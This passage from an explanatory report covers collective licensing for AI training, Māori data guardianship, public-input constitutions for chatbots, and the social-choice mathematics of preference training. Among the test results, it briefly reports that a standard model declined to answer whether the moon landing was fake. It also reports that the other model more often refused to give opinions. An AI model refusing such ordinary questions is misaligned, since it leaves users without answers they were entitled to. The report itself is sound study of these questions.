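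Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a "safe harbour", an official assurance that certain kinds of joint bargaining are legal. They also point to Parker immunity, a doctrine that can protect conduct authorised by a US state from federal antitrust law. Stronger protection could let groups forbid separate sales, but it would also make abuse easier. A group that controlled all the news in a language could demand a price that only the richest developers could pay. The collective's sliding fee reduces this danger, though this depends on the rates the collective chooses.

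### Large owners and small creators

Some publishers do better negotiating alone. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks publishers' separate deals and lawsuits, and reports that Brazil's Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. OpenAI tends to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to a former Google executive interviewed by the Reuters Institute. That publisher gets paid, and its smaller competitors lose a bargaining partner they needed. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, describes such deals as outliers that smaller companies shouldn't treat as normal.

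Payment by use gives large owners a reason to stay. If ten members shared a €1 million pool equally, a news agency that supplied half the useful material would receive €100,000. Payment by use would give it about €500,000 but leave less for small members, who may then see little benefit in belonging. A minimum payment would help small members at the large members' expense.

Small creators may have no organisation to join. Actors have unions and songwriters have collecting societies, but many illustrators and amateur photographers have neither. RSL helps creators who run their own websites, but those who post on someone else's platform depend on its operator. For example, Reddit belongs to the RSL collective, but Reddit's users wrote most of its text, and a royalty paid to Reddit doesn't automatically reach them.

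### When the representative wants something else

People who belong to the right organisation may still disagree with it. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) says that a collecting society may take over its members' rights and act as the licensor. It adds that societies must distribute royalties fairly and that codes of conduct often require them to serve members without discrimination. These duties protect a songwriter from receiving less than her share, but they don't help much if she didn't want a licence at all.

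An organisation that brings in licence fees also has reason to favour licensing over refusal. Suppose 900 members of a group want payment and 100 want no AI training. A majority vote would license everyone's work. The Internet Licensing Collective avoids this by letting each publisher refuse a particular licence, so the 900 could license their work while the 100 stayed out. This is possible because a developer can leave out 100 websites. Union members can't each choose their own rule on synthetic performers, because a studio either gives the role to a human or doesn't.

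Publishers and journalists can also disagree. A newspaper may want a licence that pays for new software, while its reporters want credit and a veto over imitations of their writing. If only the newspaper negotiates, it can give up what the reporters want in exchange for a higher fee. The Hollywood contracts address a similar conflict by requiring studios to notify the unions when they sell rights to train on union members' work.

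### Three kinds of collective licence

The law can change how collective licensing treats creators who never joined the licensing body. *Voluntary* licensing covers only members. Under *extended* licensing, a body that represents many creators makes an agreement, and the law applies it to similar creators outside the body unless they opt out. Under *statutory* licensing, the law permits the use in return for payment, so no one has to agree.

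| | Voluntary | Extended | Statutory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work it covers | Members' | Members' and similar outsiders' | Everyone's in the category |
| Can a creator refuse? | Yes, by not joining | Yes, by opting out | Usually not |
| Can a developer decline the licence? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it must pay if it uses the work under the statute |
| Example | Internet Licensing Collective | Nordic licences for uses such as broadcasting | India's 2025 proposal for AI training |

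A voluntary licence changes nothing for the illustrator, who belongs to no society. An extended licence could cover her drawings without her knowledge. The society would owe her a share, but would have to find her to pay it. Spain's government proposed extended licences for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew the plan in January 2025 after creators objected.

Statutory licensing would pay her without requiring her to join a group or bargain. But under a proposal that an Indian government committee published in December 2025, creators could not withhold their work from training, so she would lose the right to refuse, which matters most to her. A photographer who only wants fair payment might prefer statutory licensing to the other two options, especially if no society would accept him as a member.

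Developers also have reasons to like broader licences. With a voluntary licence, a developer that trains on billions of pages still has to find out which pages belong to members and deal separately with the rest. An extended or statutory licence can cover nearly all of them.

### Who has to keep the promise

A voluntary or extended agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) names as signatories the companies in an attached list and three television networks. If a start-up that clones voices hasn't signed the equivalent agreement for actors, the actor who refused a dubbed version has no claim against it under the union contract.

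One clause in the actors' contract applies even after a studio transfers a digital replica to another company. The studio remains responsible for how that company treats the replica, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to follow the same rules. The Association of Talent Agents notes that this promise must include the right to arbitrate violations. The clause can therefore protect an actor when his replica changes owners, but it doesn't cover a copy that somebody makes from a film on the internet.

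Groups also have to negotiate with every developer separately, and having separate national bodies multiplies the number of agreements. The Internet Licensing Collective hopes to reduce that number through reciprocal arrangements with national bodies, which would let one body grant licenses abroad on behalf of another's members.

A developer that signs a license pays for articles that a rival may still take for free. To limit this disadvantage, the collective is working with Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which have agreed to use RSL to validate crawlers, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026). These companies could admit Yahoo's crawler and block an unlicensed one, if that unlicensed crawler can't pass for an ordinary reader.

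## How can a community agree on one statement of what it wants from AI?

Before a group can bargain with AI developers or publish a refusal, its members have to agree on what they want. The easiest way is to count everyone's individual settings. That works when each choice affects only the person who makes it, but not when the choice concerns knowledge that belongs to many people.

A team at the University of Waikato in New Zealand faced this question when it built a speech model from the voice of a Māori speaker named Katipa. According to Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech’s values* (2026), the researcher Te Taka Keegan considers the voice Katipa's under intellectual property law but the collective's in Māori terms, because her ancestors handed it down and she has to protect it for her grandchildren. Keegan has not released the model publicly and is discussing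 it with the three tribes Katipa belongs to. The idea that she looks after the voice for other people doesn't fit a consent form, which would have needed only her agreement, or a poll of the tribes, which would have given her one vote among thousands.

Family information raises the same difficulty. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes a Māori speaker who calls information about a family or tribe inherently collective, because many people hold it at once. If nine cousins keep their family tree private but the tenth uploads it to a chatbot, the choice of the nine has no effect.

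Counting also works badly when people haven't had a chance to think through a rule. Parents might say that a school's chatbot should report every mention of self-harm to a teacher, then change their minds when a nurse warns that pupils would stop confiding in it. A tally of their first answers would count them in favor of a rule they no longer support.

### Principles and labels for Indigenous data

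Indigenous peoples have worked on collective control of data for longer than AI developers have. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that Indigenous data sovereignty is mainly about group rights, which the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also upholds. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that the Māori technologist Amber Craig wants people to treat information as a living treasure that they look after but do not own.

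In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published four principles known as CARE. *Collective benefit* means Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, and *authority to control* means they should govern it. *Responsibility* means those who work with the data must show how they support the people it comes from. *Ethics* means putting those people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage. A developer that accepts all four principles still has to find out what a particular people wants.

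Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous control of cultural heritage and data, provides digital labels that a community can attach to its material in a museum, library or database to state its own conditions for access and use. The Passamaquoddy of northeastern North America have put them on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Related labels cover genetic and biological data, and three Māori tribes have applied them to a national biodiversity database. A tribe can use these labels to signal that it is open to commercial use or that it has conditions for consent. Another label shows that several communities have rights in the same information.

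Kukutai notes that the labels have no legal force, though they help institutions and researchers who want to do the right thing. The labels suit a librarian better than a crawler, because a librarian can write to each community with rights in a recording, while a crawler needs a single answer, as it does for jointly owned songs.

### A guardianship licence for Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in New Zealand's far north, keeps the data itself. It wanted software to transcribe its archive of Māori-language interviews but had too few recordings with matching text to train a model. So it held a competition in which community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, read set sentences aloud for a $5,000 prize. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech, according to Pulitzer Center's *A New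 Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Te Hiku used these to build its first speech recognition model, which was 86% accurate.

The contributors still own their recordings, and Te Hiku acts as *kaitiaki*, or guardian. Local tribes gave permission to digitise the older archive, and a meeting of elders and other native speakers in 2013 confirmed the organisation's purpose. Te Hiku now handles requests for access according to *tikanga*, Māori custom, as Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains. It does not hold a vote among the 2,500 contributors on each request. This arrangement depends on trust that Te Hiku earned over three decades of broadcasting, so a new organisation could not copy it quickly.

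Outside developers can connect their software to Te Hiku's language tools through an application programming interface (API), but they cannot simply download the recordings. Anyone who wants to use the API must first sign a binding agreement that, according to Kukutai, forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language data. Te Hiku's licence also requires any benefit from the data to return to the people it came from.

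Te Hiku argues that the usual alternative, publishing everything for anyone to use, would mainly help outsiders, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology. Vincent and colleagues make a similar argument about open models and local newspapers.

In 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and there were doubts about whether Te Hiku could enforce it. A New Zealand government lab has since made it the default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab writes the conditions into each image, report or video so that they stay with the file when someone copies it.

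### When companies wanted the language

Soon after Te Hiku developed its recording app, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, according to ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. Te Hiku's team called this "indigenous data theft". The language-learning company Duolingo also sought Māori data. Te Hiku can refuse to share its archive, but it can't stop companies from paying individual speakers to make new recordings.

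A guardian can have wide support and still not speak for everyone. For example, not all Māori agree on where the harm comes from. Taiuru, a Māori commentator who links Te Hiku's complaint to the translation company Lionbridge, argues that Māori have commercialised the language themselves, for example with an online dictionary that charges its users. He thinks nobody objects until an outsider threatens a Māori-owned business.

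OpenAI obtained Māori speech without going through Te Hiku. In September 2022 it released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this audio included 1,381 hours of Māori. That was only 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's competition had collected. *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) criticised the release on behalf of Te Hiku's language project. A blog post of the same title (Willison, 2023) quotes its main questions, including who gave OpenAI access to Indigenous data and who gave it the right to release a model made from that data.

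Whisper is also an open-weight model, so other people already had copies. In *Māori language governance & removal*, Hugging Face user mmitchell proposed consulting Māori about the use of their data and retraining every version of the model without their language. A reply pointed out that the request was posted on the page of an English-only version.

AI models have since become highly proficient in Māori. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, describes this as a critical loss of sovereignty over the language. Te Hiku's licence can protect an archive, but the language also exists in broadcasts, videos and web pages that other people control. A Māori-run storage network announced in June 2026 should bring more material under Māori control (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*), but it can't retrieve what developers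 already have.

Te Hiku is open to eventually working with large companies. Its leaders would like people to be able to speak Māori to the assistants on their phones, and they expect to need the phone makers for that. The licence gives them starting terms for an agreement.

### How 1,000 Americans wrote a constitution

Adults in the United States have no elders or guardians to speak for them on chatbots. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a vote instead. They wanted to replace the principles in a Claude model's constitution with ones from the public.

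A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. So the people least familiar with chatbots had no say, though they may still have to deal with them at a bank or a hospital.

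Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements and made everyone vote on at least 30 before adding a new one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators merged or removed most of these, leaving 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.

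Huang and colleagues did not rank the statements by their overall share of agreement. Software first sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was then the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. For two groups, A and B:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

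The following invented figures, for groups of 650 and 350 people, show the difference from an ordinary tally:

| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Ordinary tally | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular mainly with the larger group | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Popular with both groups | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first statement would rank higher by the tally, but the second has the higher score. The experiment's cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have entered the constitution. Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They did not choose the cut-off as a measure of sufficient agreement.

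*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller of the two groups quite well, but it does little for a minority that the software hasn't identified. If 30 wheelchair users in the larger group reject a statement about disability and everybody else accepts it, agreement in their group is still 95%, so the statement passes easily.

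The researchers combined similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train it further. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, and kept everything else the same.

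About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. These are some of the test results:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
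| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

None of these differences is meaningful, so the public's principles did not make the model less capable. The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the standard model declined to answer.

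The public constitution made the model's answers to political survey questions less typical of the public. They matched those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the standard model's answers did. Huang and colleagues think this was because the model more often refused to give an opinion, in line with the American public's wish for impartiality.

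The tests compared the models' general behaviour, not whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow specific principles in a constitution. The researchers also left the model to decide between conflicting principles. For example, a participant could vote for both honesty and kindness without saying which should come first when a friend asks about a bad haircut.

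### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI asked for public input on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, who all had to be able to read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

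The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This suggests that the Spec was already close to what they wanted, but the model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement.

Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. An AI model looked for patterns and tested whether new wording would bring the rankings closer together, and separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Only the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

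OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting others on principle or as impractical. Some adopted changes only clarified wording that participants had read differently, while others altered a principle. OpenAI appears to have held back mainly on political persuasion and erotica. It worried that looser rules could allow large-scale, targeted political manipulation, and it noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence.

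These are reasonable concerns, but participants never had a chance to respond to them. If they had heard OpenAI's worry about political targeting, they might have dropped their request or suggested a narrower rule that addressed that worry. OpenAI also didn't show participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure that it interpreted their views correctly.

### What discussion changed in Montréal

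*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which discussion and local organisations played a larger part. It concerned AI-generated pictures of streets and squares, which planners can use to show residents what a place might become. Mushkani worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal for two years. The organisations contributed 634 concepts of what makes a public space good or bad, which the project condensed into six criteria. The resulting dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images.

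In a related study, 28 residents took part in interviews, rated and ranked pictures of streets, and discussed them in small groups. Discussion brought them closer together on some criteria, but other disagreements remained. Across the Montréal studies, people agreed more about qualities they could see in a picture than about social ones, such as whether a street was inclusive.

Mushkani then trained an image generator on the comparisons and asked residents to judge its pictures against the original model's. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the new model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A developer could report that 70% of those with a preference chose the new model, or that two-thirds of all judgements did not favour it. Mushkani takes the neutral answers as a sign that the city should keep consulting people, and warns against forcing those answers into a single score.

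The Montréal project gave communities more influence over the questions than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, but the company's researchers had already decided what a constitution could contain. OpenAI's participants responded to prompts that OpenAI had selected. In Montréal, local organisations supplied the criteria. The process took two years for one city and one kind of picture, so it would be hard to repeat for everything a chatbot does.

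### The answer stays with the company that asked

Anthropic adopted very little of the public constitution in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI went further by revising its Model Spec, but it chose which revisions to make. In both cases, the developer asked the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

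Other developers have no duty to consider the results. If each held its own consultation and asked different questions, the consultations would probably produce different sets of rules. A community that wants to reach all of the developers would do better to hold one consultation and publish the result.

Both companies released material that other developers can reuse. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, and OpenAI put its participants' responses on Hugging Face. The constitution is easier to reuse because it consists of short instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI's rankings apply to particular answers, so a developer would still have to infer the rules behind them.

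Te Hiku's objection to open release doesn't rule out publishing a statement of this kind. A tribe could publish its conditions for using Māori speech where every developer can read them, and share the recordings only with developers that agree to those conditions.

### Datasets of disagreement

Some researchers publish people's preferences without combining them into rules. PRISM, released in 2024, contains about 8,000 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants came from 75 countries, with samples designed to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person also filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model, so a developer can see who gave which rating. PRISM found that the ranking of the models changed with the group of people asked.

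Meta's researchers and their colleagues released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in 2025. It contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, many of them in languages other than English. In a related survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. The usual way of collecting feedback can miss this variety, because people can't show that they want a different outlook if all the answers they choose from share the same one. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied answers for people to compare.

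A dataset like this can serve as a shared statement to developers, and it keeps disagreements that a constitution would leave out. But it represents only the people in it. Someone in Kenya can't add an opinion to Community Alignment by changing a setting, and a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries includes very few from most of them. Like any other tally, it also records individual choices, which makes shared knowledge difficult to represent. For example, ratings from 20 Māori participants would not amount to a decision by their tribes.

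PRISM's known uses are mainly in research, such as the study in which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found conflicting ideas of truthfulness. A developer could also train a chatbot on either dataset without telling the participants. Averaging all the ratings would erase the disagreements that the researchers deliberately preserved.

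## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

Many preferences don't need combining, because following them hardly affects anyone else. If one actor refuses voice cloning and another welcomes it, a developer can follow both preferences. Conflict begins when following one person's preference determines what other people get, as with a rule for how a shared model answers everyone.

Even then, a developer can sometimes avoid a compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type values its favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. A model that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 1/2, whatever mix of answers it gives, while a model that can tell the types apart and gives each its favourite achieves 1. But the developer needs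 to know something about the user, so this doesn't work for a stranger's first question. It also can't settle the dispute over artists' styles, because the illustrator objects to the pictures the teacher receives.

### One question answered three ways

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims for a model whose users disagree. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable), the model presents all the reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective that someone specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

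*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

| Aim | What the model does | What a preference signal must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three positions | A position, with evidence that it is reasonable or has enough support |
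| Steerable | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if the user asks for that | The perspective to follow, in enough detail to apply it |
| Distributional | Favours the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers | Many people's answers, and the population they represent |

One person's portable profile is enough to steer a model. A petition could show that a position has support, but not how common it is, so distributional pluralism needs a representative survey.

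Each aim also leaves the developer with a decision. With Overton pluralism, the developer has to decide which answers count as "reasonable", and a bad choice creates false balance. With steering, it has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype. With distributional pluralism, it has to choose a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that would be for a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

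Researchers have made technical progress. *Modular Pluralism*, an earlier system, used one model to summarise the views of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present a range of views. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, match survey results by prompting a model to play many characters and weighting their answers. On new questions from 14 US surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points.

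A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reversed these figures would still match the overall share of 50%.

The three aims work better for opinions than for actions. Suppose 60% of people think image generators should refuse to imitate living artists. A generator that followed the distributional aim would randomly refuse the teacher's request 60% of the time, which would satisfy neither her nor the illustrator. A generator that explained both sides would still have to either make the picture or refuse.

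### How training turns choices into one score

Developers settle many such questions through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

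The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, e is about 2.718, and P is the predicted chance that someone prefers a to b. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a scores 1 point higher and 88% when it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

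This treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the money. The reward model isn't given users' incomes, so Siththaranjan and colleagues call income "hidden context".

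They proved that with hidden context, the scores rank answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why the result holds in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers in the order of their actual win rates.

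Suppose 100 people compare three replies to a friend who asks about a bad haircut. Reply A is blunt, B is tactful and C avoids the question. Of the 100, 51 rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. In an election by Borda count, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0:

| Reply | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 102 | 0 | 102 |
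| B, tactful | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C, evasive | 0 | 49 | 49 |

With three options, A, B and C, Borda count can choose B even though a majority prefers A to both B and C, so A would win every two-way vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count that carry over to preference training.

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these 100 people would predict that 67% of them prefer B to A, when only 49% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does. These predictions are wrong because the model has to place all three replies on one line, and no placement matches all of the preferences.

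The tactful reply may still be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 49 people rank the blunt one last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly accepted answers over divisive ones, though critics object that this rewards blandness.

Technical choices can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. This turns training into the Copeland rule, which counts how many two-way contests an answer wins, so A would beat B. If a chatbot generates ten paraphrases of one reply for people to compare, the extra copies can also change the scores of the other replies.

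Further training can magnify a small lead. In the idealised formula, training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(s × gap), where s is the strength of training and the gap is the difference between their scores, here about 0.71. If both replies were equally common before, B becomes about twice as common as A when s is 1, and about 1,200 times as common when s is 10.

### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

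*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. The field's best-known result, published by Kenneth Arrow in 1951, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow assumed that people may hold any ranking and that the group's ranking must be consistent. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

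- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person always decides the result.

Borda count breaks the second condition. If nobody had considered the evasive reply, A would have beaten B by 51 to 49, so adding an option that nobody ranks first changes the winner. Majority voting on each pair meets the second condition but can produce a cycle. If one third of people rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

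Another theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, shows that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and three or more options can win, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by lying. In the haircut example, the 51 could claim to rank B last. A would then win with 102 points, against 100 for C and 98 for B. But if three of the other 49 claimed to rank C first, C would rise to 103. C, the evasive reply, would then win, although all 100 people actually prefer B, the tactful one.

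Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined such lies in AI training. They assumed each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. In the worst case, one person could almost completely spoil the result of one existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cared about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that with *k* people giving feedback, any method that makes lying useless can do *k* times worse than the best possible result. Such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and both can suit the rest of the group badly.

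Their partial remedy is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median. Suppose three people want a chatbot's strictness set at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10. If the third claims to want 10, the average rises from 4 to 5.3, closer to the 6 they want, but the median stays at 4. The method gives people only a small incentive to lie, provided the developer can adjust the features independently, has enough varied comparisons from each person, and knows which comparisons came from whom.

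### What a reward model should guarantee

No rule has every desirable property, so researchers have asked which properties a reward model should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proposes two main requirements, or axioms. *Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must get the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores must produce it. For the haircut replies, this ranking is A, B, C.

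Ge and colleagues proved that standard training can violate both when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. The violation of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers. The violation occurs because all the scores depend on the same few weights. Adjusting the weights to fit many comparisons about politeness, for example, can reverse the order of two answers that everyone ranks the same way.

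In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example of a preference that a linear reward cannot express. Three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, such as length. A linear score can favour long answers or short ones, but it can never put the middle one first, even if everyone likes it best. Nasipuri and colleagues also correct a value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which leaves the theorem intact. They cite a later result that more complex polynomial scores can fail as well.

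Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, each time preferring the answer that wins the most two-way contests, as long as this respects unanimous preferences and a linear score can still express the result. The rule assumes that each person's own ranking fits a linear score, but real people's rankings may not. Nasipuri and colleagues allow small departures from linearity and measure how large they have to be. On a dataset of real preferences, the linear part of their reward still violated the axioms, but 16% less often than standard linear training did.

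The same mathematics applies to written constitutions. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter that judges which of two answers follows it better. For example, a principle of honesty might vote for a blunt reply about a haircut, and a principle of kindness for a tactful one. The paper argues that the linear model is more realistic for a few principles than for a large population.

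### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one reply to the other. Suppose the 51 people value the blunt reply at 1 and the tactful one at 0.9, while the 49 value them at 0 and 1. The blunt reply averages 0.51 and the tactful one 0.95. If the two groups instead value the tactful reply at 0.1 and 0.2, its average falls to 0.15 and the blunt reply has the higher average, although nobody's ranking has changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value.

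In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much value a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves. With a distortion of 2, people could get, on average, as little as half the value that was possible.

They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. The number β (beta) measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

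(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For large β, this is close to β / 2. The distortion of Borda count can be higher but never exceeds the square of this expression:

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. People who sometimes choose the answer they like less do so more often when the difference is small. If they never made mistakes, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

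The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. With β at 5, suppose 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The average value of A is about two and a half times that of any other answer. But A wins half its comparisons, because the small group almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. The other answers also win half of theirs, so no method can identify A as the best answer from these comparisons.

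Gölz and colleagues found that the best possible guarantee comes from another method, Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in two-way comparisons. Standard training can do much worse once it includes the penalty for changing the chatbot too much, with distortion that grows exponentially in β.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning is better for every question. It would always give the blunt reply about the haircut, which was the worse choice when people valued the tactful reply at 0.9 and 1. People may also want something other than a high average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first.

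Better data can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population. This favours datasets such as PRISM, which keep one person's answers together. Knowing which groups a user belongs to also helps. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 28% better than the result of Nash learning, but only 8% better than the result of their group-based method.

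### If every developer picks the same winner

These theorems concern one model or one training process. Their implications for many developers are inferences, except where a source has studied the question.

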